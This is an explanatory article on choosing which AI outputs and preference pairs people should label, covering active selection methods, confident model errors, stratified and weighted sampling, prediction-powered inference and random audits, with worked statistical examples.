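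The flipped labels also partly explain why chat models trained on RLTHF's labels beat those trained on a full set of "human" labels. Their win rates were 58.1% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for the full set. When pairs were selected at random, the win rates were 52.5% and 59.8%. These results give some support to RLTHF's choice of pairs, but the same simulated annotator supplied the labels in every case.

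The selected 6% of labels would also take more than 6% of the hours. In the earlier invented example, obvious pairs took one minute and the others took five. If every selected pair took five minutes, 6% of the labels would take about 9% of the time. That would still be a large saving, but these experiments can't confirm it because they had no human labelers to time.

### Asking where a hundred predictions differ

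In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a reward model to select which pair of responses to have labelled. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model, and each head predicts the probability that one response will beat the other. The researchers request a choice on the pair for which those predictions vary most, and they update both the reward model and the chat model after every 64 choices.

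This rule works much like the expected information gain described earlier, because the variance is zero when all the heads make the same prediction and high when they strongly favour different responses.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a standard system trained on 200,000. All the choices came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human feedback. The simulator predicts the probability of each choice, and a random draw decides the winner. Its choices are therefore noisy, but they don't include the errors people make when they get tired or skim a long answer. The simulator also scored the final chat models, so learning its mistakes would have raised a model's score.

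The tenfold saving includes several changes besides the choice of pairs.

| Version | Which model writes the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Random |
| Periodic | A version replaced every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | The current model, updated every 64 choices | Random |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated every 64 choices | Largest variance |

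The tenfold figure compares the first version with the last. The online version also includes a small adjustment that stops the chat model from collapsing during training, as happened with earlier online methods. Only the comparison between the online and information-directed versions comes close to isolating the effect of how pairs are chosen. The reward model's design also differs between those two, but that change didn't help the other versions. The paper charts this comparison but doesn't give a number for the saving.

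According to a review of the paper in The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the periodic and online versions helped but did not close the gap. Selection therefore seems to have contributed to the saving, but it must account for less than a factor of ten. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier research on active exploration found twofold to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

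The paper's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both to predict that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the offline one. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts, so the prediction for the offline method goes about 5,000 times beyond the data. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the projected saving.

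The examples in the paper suggest that some of the saving comes from avoiding pairs of equivalent answers. In one example, the task is to say whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral". In the other example, the two answers in the least informative pair give the same explanation of a 1933 US order on gold in almost the same words.

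These examples come from the reward model before it had received any feedback on which responses people prefer. Asghari and colleagues note that once the model has learned that one response will very likely win, it will also assign little value to that comparison. Two examples can't show how often the method avoided each kind of pair. But 16 responses from the same model will often be alike, so random selection would probably produce many equivalent pairs. The selected question can also be quick to answer, since a person can compare "positive" with "Neutral" in seconds.

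The method also suggests how to reconcile the conflicting results on large and small gaps. The labels on uncertain pairs train the reward model. The chat model then learns partly from extra pairs made of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, which nobody has to label. This fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that choosing the most uncertain pairs helped reward models slightly but worked worse than choosing random pairs for DPO.

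The benefit of asking about uncertain pairs also depends on how a developer measures uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several ways to estimate it. Selecting pairs with an ensemble clearly beat random selection, as did two other methods. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network, did not, and the paper's own method only matched random selection. Oh and colleagues, who found no advantage over random pairs, did not use an ensemble or any other estimate of how uncertain the reward itself was, which may partly explain their result.

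### A simulation without any text

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* at least used real prompts and responses, whereas *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items that had hidden scores but no content. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments that pair players with similar records. The method starts with random pairs and updates each item's rating after every round. It then ranks possible pairs by p(1−p), so the most evenly matched pairs come first.

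The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs scored with the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to estimate the hidden scores better than the method did, so the saving was about 86%. However, 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons would cover each pair three or four times on average. Each comparison in this simulation also gives information only about the ranking of the same 100 items, whereas a reward model learns from the text of the responses and can apply what it learns from one pair to thousands of others.

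The result is therefore more relevant to ranking a fixed set of models, as Arena does, than to training a reward model. Even for ranking, it may tell us little about obvious pairs, because it is unclear how many the simulation contained. According to the text, an item with a 400-point lead should win about 90% of the time, but the paper's formula gives 73%. At 73%, even a large difference in quality would leave the outcome quite uncertain.

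Developers who use the method also have to wait for each round's results before choosing the next pairs. With random selection, they can send out all the pairs at once.

### Fewer labels from better judges

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google has tried a similar approach with real experts who review advertisements. A language model first labels each ad as clickbait or harmless. The team then groups similar ads within each label and finds where groups with different labels overlap. From these overlaps, it sends experts the ads that are very similar but have different labels. If there are too many, it prioritises those that cover more of the range of ads.

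The team uses the experts' labels both to retrain the model and to test it, splitting them at random between the two, and then repeats the process. It stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when the model no longer improves. In the experiments, the models always stopped improving before reaching that level of agreement.

The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by kappa. The baseline used about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. For training, the new process used about 400 expert-labelled ads on the easier task and 250 on the harder one.

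| Model | Task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemini Nano-1 | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gemini Nano-2 (3.25 billion parameters) | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Nano-2 | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model performed about as well as the baseline with a tiny fraction of the data. The larger model improved a lot but remained well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. The post also mentions data reductions of up to 10,000 times for larger models in production, but doesn't give those models' results.

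The experts did somewhat more labelling than the training figures suggest. They also labelled about 250 ads to test models on the easier task and 150 on the harder one. At least two experts rated each ad, which implies roughly 1,300 judgements for the easier task and 800 for the harder one. That is still about one hundredth of the number of crowd labels, although an expert's time costs more.

Selection was only one of the differences between the two datasets. The crowd workers' labels matched the experts' only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang write that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which suggests that label quality mattered a great deal. The mix of ads also differed, with about 40% of the selected ads breaking the rules, compared with about 5% in the crowd data. To measure the effect of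 selection alone, Krause and Chang would have needed a third model trained on randomly chosen ads with expert labels.

That third model would probably have done badly for an unrelated reason. Fewer than 1% of ads in Google's normal traffic are clickbait, so a random sample of 400 would contain fewer than four. Selection is much more clearly useful when people are looking for something rare than when they are comparing two ordinary answers. The test ads also came from the selection process, so the scores measure performance on confusing ads and may not apply to typical ones.

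Skywork-Reward-V2 measures the benefit of better judging more directly. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0% on a set of benchmarks. They then had the same annotators check pairs under three conditions and trained a new reward model on the data from each.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4% | 0.4 points |
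| Also AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1% | 1.1 points |
| Also a strict procedure, search engines and AI tools | 74.2% | 3.2 points |

The researchers used different pairs for each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The gap between the first two rows could therefore be due to the pairs, but the gain from the full procedure is too large to explain that way. Choosing the right pair will not help much if a developer sends a faulty Python function to someone who can't run it.

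In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues found that having language models check the labels without human guidance raised the average by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the average by 0.9 points over their unaided checks. A human label can therefore be useful both for its own pair and as an example for a model.

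Some methods send uncertain pairs to another model instead of a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends them to a more capable language model during training and immediately uses its verdicts to update the chat model. This saves human labels, but the more capable model may make the same mistakes as the reward model. In *Hybrid Preferences*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be under different ways of dividing the work between people and AI, then chose the division predicted to give the best one.

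### Confident errors

These methods usually don't send an item to people if the model is confidently wrong about it. RLTHF accepts the labels that its reward model supports most strongly. Asghari and colleagues' method skips pairs on which the heads agree. Google's process sends experts only ads that resemble others with the opposite label, so it could miss a new kind of misleading ad if the model labels that ad and everything similar as harmless.

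When a model is confident about a large enough share of its labels, the confident labels will contain more errors than the uncertain ones. Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs. It is confident about 9,000 of them and right 95% of the time, and uncertain about the other 1,000 and right 60% of the time. The confident labels include 450 errors and the uncertain ones 400. If people correct every error among the uncertain labels, accuracy rises from 91.5% to 95.5%, but the 450 errors among the confident labels remain because nobody checks them.

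RLTHF includes a small check of its confident region. Before the first round, people look at a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, which would be at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. That is enough to find out whether the language model's labels broadly fit the task, but too few to find narrower problems. If one confident label in 1,000 had a particular kind of error, a sample of 160 would have only about a 15% chance of including such an error. RLTHF then trains the next reward model on the confident labels, which can reinforce any errors they contain.

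The 100 heads in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* can share such errors, because they all depend on the same language model, which stays fixed while the heads train. If that model doesn't encode the fact that one answer gives a child an adult's dose, the heads have little basis for making different predictions. Asghari and colleagues start each head from different random values to make their predictions vary, but this can't supply information the shared model lacks.

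These errors can also do more damage than an error rate suggests. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, prove a result about training on a mixture of correct human labels and imperfect AI labels. In their formula, the mixture is worth at least as much as this number of correct labels:

human labels + AI labels × (1 − 2 × AI error rate)²

With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 AI labels that are wrong 10% of the time, the total is 1,000 + 10,000 × 0.64, or 7,400. At an error rate of 25%, it falls to 3,500. This is a strong argument for using AI labels, but it assumes that the errors are random. If the errors are all in one kind of pair, such as answers that cite invented studies, nearly all the labels for that kind may be wrong. Adding more AI labels would then make the mistake harder to correct.

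Comparing the model with labels that people have already checked can reveal its confident errors. Liu and colleagues did this in the first stage of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. They tested the current reward model on human-checked pairs and used each pair to retrieve similar ones for further labelling. If the reward model was wrong, they retrieved eight, however confident it had been. If it was right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence increased, such as four when it gave the correct response a 60% chance and one when it gave it 90%.

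This catches a confident error only if the human-checked set includes a similar pair. The second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs, had no human checks. Liu and colleagues kept a pair's existing label without further review if the reward model gave that label more than a 50% chance of being right. A wrong label therefore passed whenever the reward model made the same mistake.

CoAct reserves some of its human checks for finding confident errors. It has a language model answer each maths or physics problem several times and treats the most common final answer as correct. As in other methods, people check the problems with the least consistent answers. But they also check some problems with highly consistent answers, starting with those least similar, in the model's internal representations, to problems people have already confirmed it got right.

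CoAct raised the accuracy of one of the two models tested from 23.5% to 43.6% after four rounds on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Random selection reached 34.6%, and the best competing rule reached 39.4%. On the harder MATH test, CoAct trailed random selection after the first round, 8.5% to 11.4%. CoAct also trains on its own confident labels and on new problems that the model writes, so these results don't show how much the check for confident errors contributed.

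The check also depends on a guess about where such errors occur. A trick question that looks much like a problem the model has already solved would seem safe, even if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. To find such errors without guessing where they are, people also have to judge some randomly chosen items, including ones where no model shows uncertainty.

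## Moving effort to hard cases without biasing the data

If a developer has people judge mostly hard items, the labels no longer represent the system's ordinary output, and a plain average of them will be wrong. A random sample of that output can catch errors that the model makes with confidence, and shows how often they happen.

Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 outputs, and its developer wants to know how many failed. 9,000 are easy items, such as short factual answers, and 1% of them fail. The other 1,000 are hard, such as long code changes, and 30% of them fail. That makes 90 easy failures and 300 hard ones, so the true failure rate is 3.9%. The developer can tell which items are easy but doesn't know the failure rates, and can have humans label only 1,000 outputs. These figures are invented, and the results are calculated as if the outputs came from a much larger stream.

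If the developer picks the 1,000 items at random, the standard error is √(0.039 × 0.961 / 1,000), or 0.61 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 2.7% and 5.1%. If the developer instead labels 661 easy items and 339 hard ones, people will find about 7 failures among the easy items and 102 among the hard ones. The plain average is then 10.8%, nearly three times the true rate, even if every label is correct. The developer can correct this by weighting each group's failure rate by the group's true share of all items: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

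### How to split the labels

The split of 661 and 339 labels comes from Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For a failure rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The products are 9,000 × 0.0995, or about 895, for the easy items and 1,000 × 0.458, or about 458, for the hard ones, so the easy items get 66% of the labels.

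| Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error after correction | Rate without correction | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 900, at random | About 100, at random | 0.61 points | 3.9% | 39 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.55 | 3.9% | 39 |
| 661 | 339 | 0.43 | 10.8% | 108 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.45 | 15.5% | 155 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.91 | 27.1% | 271 |

The first row is the plain random sample, which needs no correction. The second has a slightly smaller error because the developer fixes the number of hard items in advance instead of leaving it to chance. Neyman's split cuts the error to 0.43 points, and a random sample would need about 2,000 labels to match it.

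The best design for measuring the overall failure rate still gives two thirds of the labels to easy items, because there are so many of them that a small error in their estimated failure rate has a large effect on the total. A developer who gives 90% of the labels to hard items gets a less precise estimate than one who picks items at random. An even split is almost as precise as the best design, so the developer doesn't need to guess the failure rates exactly.

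If the developer mainly wants failures to fix, the design in the last row is best, with 271 failures, but it can't also give a good estimate of the failure rate.

Hard labels usually take longer, which pushes the best split further towards easy items. If a hard label takes four times as long, the rule divides the hard group's share by the square root of four, and easy items get about 80% of the labels but only about half of the hours. The advantage over random sampling also shrinks. Random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many hours to match the best split, compared with twice as many when all labels take the same time.

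### What a trained model learns

Uneven sampling does less damage to a model that predicts each result separately. Suppose the developer trains a classifier on the 1,000 labels to predict which outputs will fail. If the classifier can distinguish easy items from hard ones, it will learn failure rates of about 1% and 30% from either sample, because labelling more hard items doesn't change how often a hard item fails. If it can't, it will learn a single rate for all items, 3.9% from the random sample and 10.8% from the uneven one.

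Statisticians call a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Uneven sampling need not bias such a model, including a reward model that predicts the choice between two responses. A misspecified model can't fit every kind of pair, so its predictions depend on the mix of training data. For example, suppose a crude reward model can use only length, and the longer response wins 70% of easy pairs and 20% of hard ones. If 90% of the training pairs are easy, the model learns that longer responses win 65% of the time. If 80% are hard, it learns that they win only 30% of the time, and it will then pick the wrong response in most easy pairs.

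This assumes that the developer chose the pairs using only information available before they were labeled. Selecting pairs by their labels can bias even a correctly specified model. Suppose that, for each pair in a set, 80% of annotators would prefer response A. If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones, A wins 98% of the pairs that remain, and a model trained on them will be far too confident. A developer who discards pairs because annotators called them close, as Meta did for Llama 3, is also selecting by the label.

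### Weighting each label

The correction by group is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting, which weights each labelled item by one divided by its chance of selection. Under Neyman's split, an easy item has a 7.3% chance of selection and a hard item has a 33.9% chance, so each labelled easy item counts as 13.6 items and each labelled hard item as 2.95. On average the sample contains 6.6 failures among easy items and 101.7 among hard ones, and 6.6 × 13.6 + 101.7 × 2.95 gives the true total of 390 failures. The method also works without groups if a developer gives each output its own chance of selection, based for example on how uncertain a reward model is about it.

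Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected. If the developer skips the easy items and assumes they are fine, the estimate will be 3.0% no matter how many hard ones people judge, and it will miss 90 of the 390 failures.

Giving easy items a very small chance of being judged causes a different problem. Suppose people judge 950 hard items and only 50 easy ones, so that each easy label stands for 180 outputs. About 60% of such samples contain no easy failures, and the estimate is about 3.0%. Another 31% contain exactly one, which raises the estimate to about 4.8%. The estimates average out to the correct 3.9%, but a single estimate is almost never close to it.

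### Corrections for active selection

Researchers who study active selection have often ignored this bias. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, checked 15 highly cited papers that used active selection to train neural networks on images, and only two mentioned the problem. In their own experiments, the unweighted average overstated a model's error because active selection had picked the hardest items.

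Ordinary inverse-probability weights are not quite right when a developer picks items one at a time, because each pick leaves fewer items to choose from. Farquhar and colleagues derived a weight that allows for this. If there are N items, M labels in total, and a chance q of picking a particular item at step m, then its weight is:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With 10,000 items and 1,000 labels, an item twice as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of 0.55 if it is picked first and 0.50 if it is picked last. An item half as likely to be picked gets a weight between 1.9 and 2.0. If the developer labels everything, all the weights are 1.

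Whether to use these weights in training depends on the model. The weights improved a straight line fitted to curved data, where oversampling unusual points had pulled the line away from most of the other points. But they made small image-classifying neural networks slightly worse in most tests. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a network tends to fit its training examples too closely, which makes its error look too low, while selecting hard examples makes the error look too high. These biases partly cancel out, so removing only one can increase the total bias.

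The same might happen with reward models, which are also neural networks that can overfit. But one of the networks in these tests had only about 80,000 parameters, so the tests are weak evidence about a model with billions. The case for weighting is much stronger in evaluation, because the model being tested doesn't learn from the labels. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it there, where it has little downside.

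*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) developed that idea into a method for choosing which test items to label. The method worked on image classifiers, but *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions adapted to language models did no better than random selection. Both versions used a smaller model's uncertainty to estimate the larger model's. A question with low uncertainty for the smaller model but high uncertainty for the larger one was unlikely to be selected, and had a very large weight if it was.

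Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with five groups. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and questions with more varied answers go into higher groups. The method then gives each group labels in proportion to:

size × (√(p(1−p)) + 0.75)

Here p is the average consistency of the smaller model's answers in that group. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so an item in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be labelled as one in the most certain group. In the worked example, if p matched the true pass rates of 99% and 70%, this rule would give easy items about 86% of the labels and a standard error of 0.50 points, compared with 0.43 for Neyman's method and 0.61 for random selection. Although its standard error is higher than Neyman's, this rule depends much less on the smaller model being right.

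On four benchmarks, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random selection to reach the same precision. Liu and colleagues describe this as a saving in expert annotation, but the benchmarks already had answer keys, so the experiments tested the sampling without involving any experts.

### Using a model's verdicts as well

A developer can also have an AI judge assess every output and use human labels to correct the judge's average, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of the 10,000 outputs as failures. People then label a random sample of 1,000 and find 41 failures, while the judge flagged 52. The judge overstated the failure rate in the sample by 1.1 points, so the corrected estimate for all the outputs is 5.0% − 1.1%, or 3.9%.

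Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend this to uneven sampling. Each item contributes the model's prediction, plus a correction if a person labelled it:

estimate = average of [prediction + (label − prediction) / chance of selection]

The correction is zero for unlabelled items. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, but its precision depends on how often the judge is wrong. If the judge in the example is wrong on 2% of outputs, 1,000 random labels give a standard error of 0.47 points, compared with 0.61 without the judge. If it is wrong on 4%, the standard error rises to 0.63, and the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. That judge is right 96% of the time, slightly less often than someone who always guessed "no failure", who would be right 96.1% of the time.

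The developer can avoid most of this loss by giving a weak judge's predictions less influence. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes more optimistically that even a judge whose ratings only modestly predict human ratings reduces the number of human reviews needed, and it gives a formula for the size of the reduction.

Zrnic and Candès prove that the best probability of labelling an item is proportional to the expected size of the model's error on that item. If the model predicts a 1% failure rate for every easy item and 30% for every hard one, a hard item is 4.6 times as likely to be labelled as an easy one, the same ratio as in Neyman's split. They tested the method by hiding the labels in existing datasets and revealing only those it selected.

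| Quantity estimated | Labels saved compared with random labels alone | Labels saved compared with random labels plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | Over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four rows, using predictions saved far more labels than choosing which items to label. For the Biden question, if random sampling alone required 100 labels, adding predictions would reduce that to about 20, and also choosing which items to label would reduce it to about 15. The survey and income predictions came from models trained on the other half of each dataset, and the savings don't account for the labels used in that training.

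When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten answers, selecting items by the model's uncertainty did worse than selecting at random. When they retrained the model after every 100 new answers, uncertainty-based selection needed 30% to 35% fewer answers than random selection. But the random version kept its original weak model, so some of that reduction came from retraining rather than from choosing better items.

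### When the model is too sure

Overconfidence is the main danger in all these methods, because the model's confidence determines which items people see. Suppose the developer in the example believes that one easy item in 10,000 fails, when the true rate is one in 100. Neyman's rule then gives easy items only 164 labels, and the standard error rises to 0.72 points, higher than with random selection.

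A simple remedy is to mix the chosen probabilities with those of uniform random sampling. Zrnic and Candès give the two equal weight by default when they select items one at a time. In the example, this raises the number of labels spent on easy items from 164 to 532 and cuts the error to 0.44 points, almost as low as with the best possible split. It also gives every item at least a 5% chance of selection, so no label stands for more than 20 items.

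In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) instead use data to choose the mixture. They first label some items to learn how large the model's errors are, then pick the mixture that should give the most precise estimate even if those errors are somewhat larger than they appear. In one set of tests, GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation and rated its own confidence. Sampling by confidence alone often gave very imprecise estimates. The mixture almost never did worse than random or confidence-based sampling, and sometimes did much better than both.

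The guarantee behind this holds for large samples and depends on estimating the errors well. Li and colleagues also warn that the result is sensitive to how much extra error the developer allows for. With a small budget, a fixed half-and-half mixture may be safer.

### How many human labels to buy

The methods so far take the number of human labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many to buy when each item can have a cheap rating, an expensive one or both. If the developer chooses items at random, the best share to send to the expensive rater is:

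share = √[(cheap cost / expensive cost) × error / (variance − error)]

The variance is that of the expensive ratings, and the error is the average squared difference between the two raters. In the worked example, the variance is 0.0375. With that variance, if a human label costs 100 times as much as the judge's verdict, people should label about 11% of outputs when the judge is wrong on 2% of them, and 6% when it is wrong on 1%. If the judge is wrong on more than about 3.7%, the formula no longer applies and the developer should pay for human labels only.

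Under a second rule, an item's chance of getting an expensive rating rises in proportion to the cheap rater's expected error on that item. Items whose expected error passes a threshold always get one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used this rule to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). It cost about 40% as much as using only expensive ratings to reach the same precision. Both raters were AI models. The expensive one was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each pair, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's choices. Two similar models may agree more often than a model and a person would.

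A test with real human labels, which recorded whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source, also showed savings. But choosing which items to label added little to the gain from labelling the right number at random, because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty hardly varied between items. Choosing helped most when Angelopoulos and colleagues kept only the quarter of pairs with the lowest uncertainty and the quarter with the highest. A developer whose items are all about equally hard can label the right number at random and keep most of the benefit.

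More recent work relaxes some of the assumptions. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, allow several models with different prices and choose which should assess each item. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) covers contested judgements, where the developer wants to know each demographic group's average opinion. Its method starts with a random sample of annotators, then collects more labels from the groups whose opinions the model predicts worst.

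Another common problem arises when a developer checks the results after every batch and stops once they look precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned check, but a higher chance of missing it at least once over many checks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops. On Chatbot Arena, its method needed about 870 human labels to reach a width of 10 points, 21% fewer than the 1,100 that the best competing method needed.

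This flexibility requires extra labels. If the developer fixes the number of labels in advance, even an ordinary 99% interval of that width needs only about 660 random labels. The method is worth using only if the developer wants the option of stopping early.

### Apparent reliability in adaptive judging

Uneven sampling can also make a set of judgements look more reliable than it is. Education researchers found this problem in comparative judgement, where teachers mark essays by repeatedly choosing the better of two. A statistical model much like Bradley–Terry turns the choices into a score for each essay. A reliability statistic estimates how much of the variation between scores is real, where 1 means all of it. To save effort, some systems pair essays whose results so far are similar.

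Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can push this statistic above 0.8 even when the choices are random. A likely reason is that early luck keeps affecting the scores. Suppose an essay wins its first three comparisons by chance. The system then pairs it with other early winners, and it wins about half the time. Its score stays high because the model rates those opponents as strong, although they were only lucky too. The essay rarely meets the early losers, so the mistake isn't corrected, and the gap between the two groups looks like a real difference in quality.

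Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores matched an examiner's marks slightly better than the adaptive scores did. Choosing the method with the higher reported reliability would therefore have meant choosing one that was no better, and possibly worse.

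According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), two companies that run these systems responded to the criticism. Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest of the companies, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes a fix that the software team behind the original system later developed.

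The problem could easily affect AI evaluation. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* warns that Swiss tournaments can greatly increase the bias, and Swiss InfoGain uses the same kind of pairing. Adaptive pairing may still order the items well, but a developer who uses it should check the scores against a separate set of randomly paired comparisons.

### Setting up a random audit

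All these methods require the developer to set up two things before labelling starts. Every item must have a minimum chance of selection, including items that a model rates as settled. With a minimum of 3%, no label stands for more than 33 items. The developer must also select items for human review at random, and record each item's chance of selection at that moment. The developer can't reliably work out that chance later, because the model that set it may have changed.

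The recorded selection probabilities are accurate only if people label every item the system selects. If annotators skip long agent logs, those logs are less likely to be labeled than recorded, and the estimate will undercount their failures. Items that someone adds because they look suspicious should be excluded from the estimate, since they have no recorded probability.

A random audit sample makes all this easier to check. The developer picks some items at random, has people judge them without seeing the model's verdict, and compares the result with the weighted estimate from the rest of the data. A large gap suggests an error in the weights, the recorded chances or the labels.

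The size of the audit limits which error rates it can rule out. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

| Items audited, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
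| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If people audit 300 easy items and find no errors, the error rate could therefore still be up to about 1%. In the worked example, that could mean 90 failures among the 9,000 easy items, almost a quarter of all failures. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Such an audit takes fairly little time, five hours for 300 easy items at a minute each. But the developer can't learn much about individual topics by dividing the same sample into ten. If 30 answers to medical questions contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%, so a topic where errors are dangerous needs its own audit.

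The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare, the true error rate could be up to about 1.4% even when an audit of 300 items finds no errors. Planting items with known answers can help estimate how many errors reviewers miss.

Random audits are impractical for finding the rarest failures. Anthropic's search for serious cybersecurity incidents found them in only about one in 69 million transcripts. By the rule of three, people would have to read about 207 million random transcripts and find no incidents to show that the rate was below one in 69 million. Developers need targeted searches to find such cases, but can use random audits to check how often those searches miss more common problems.
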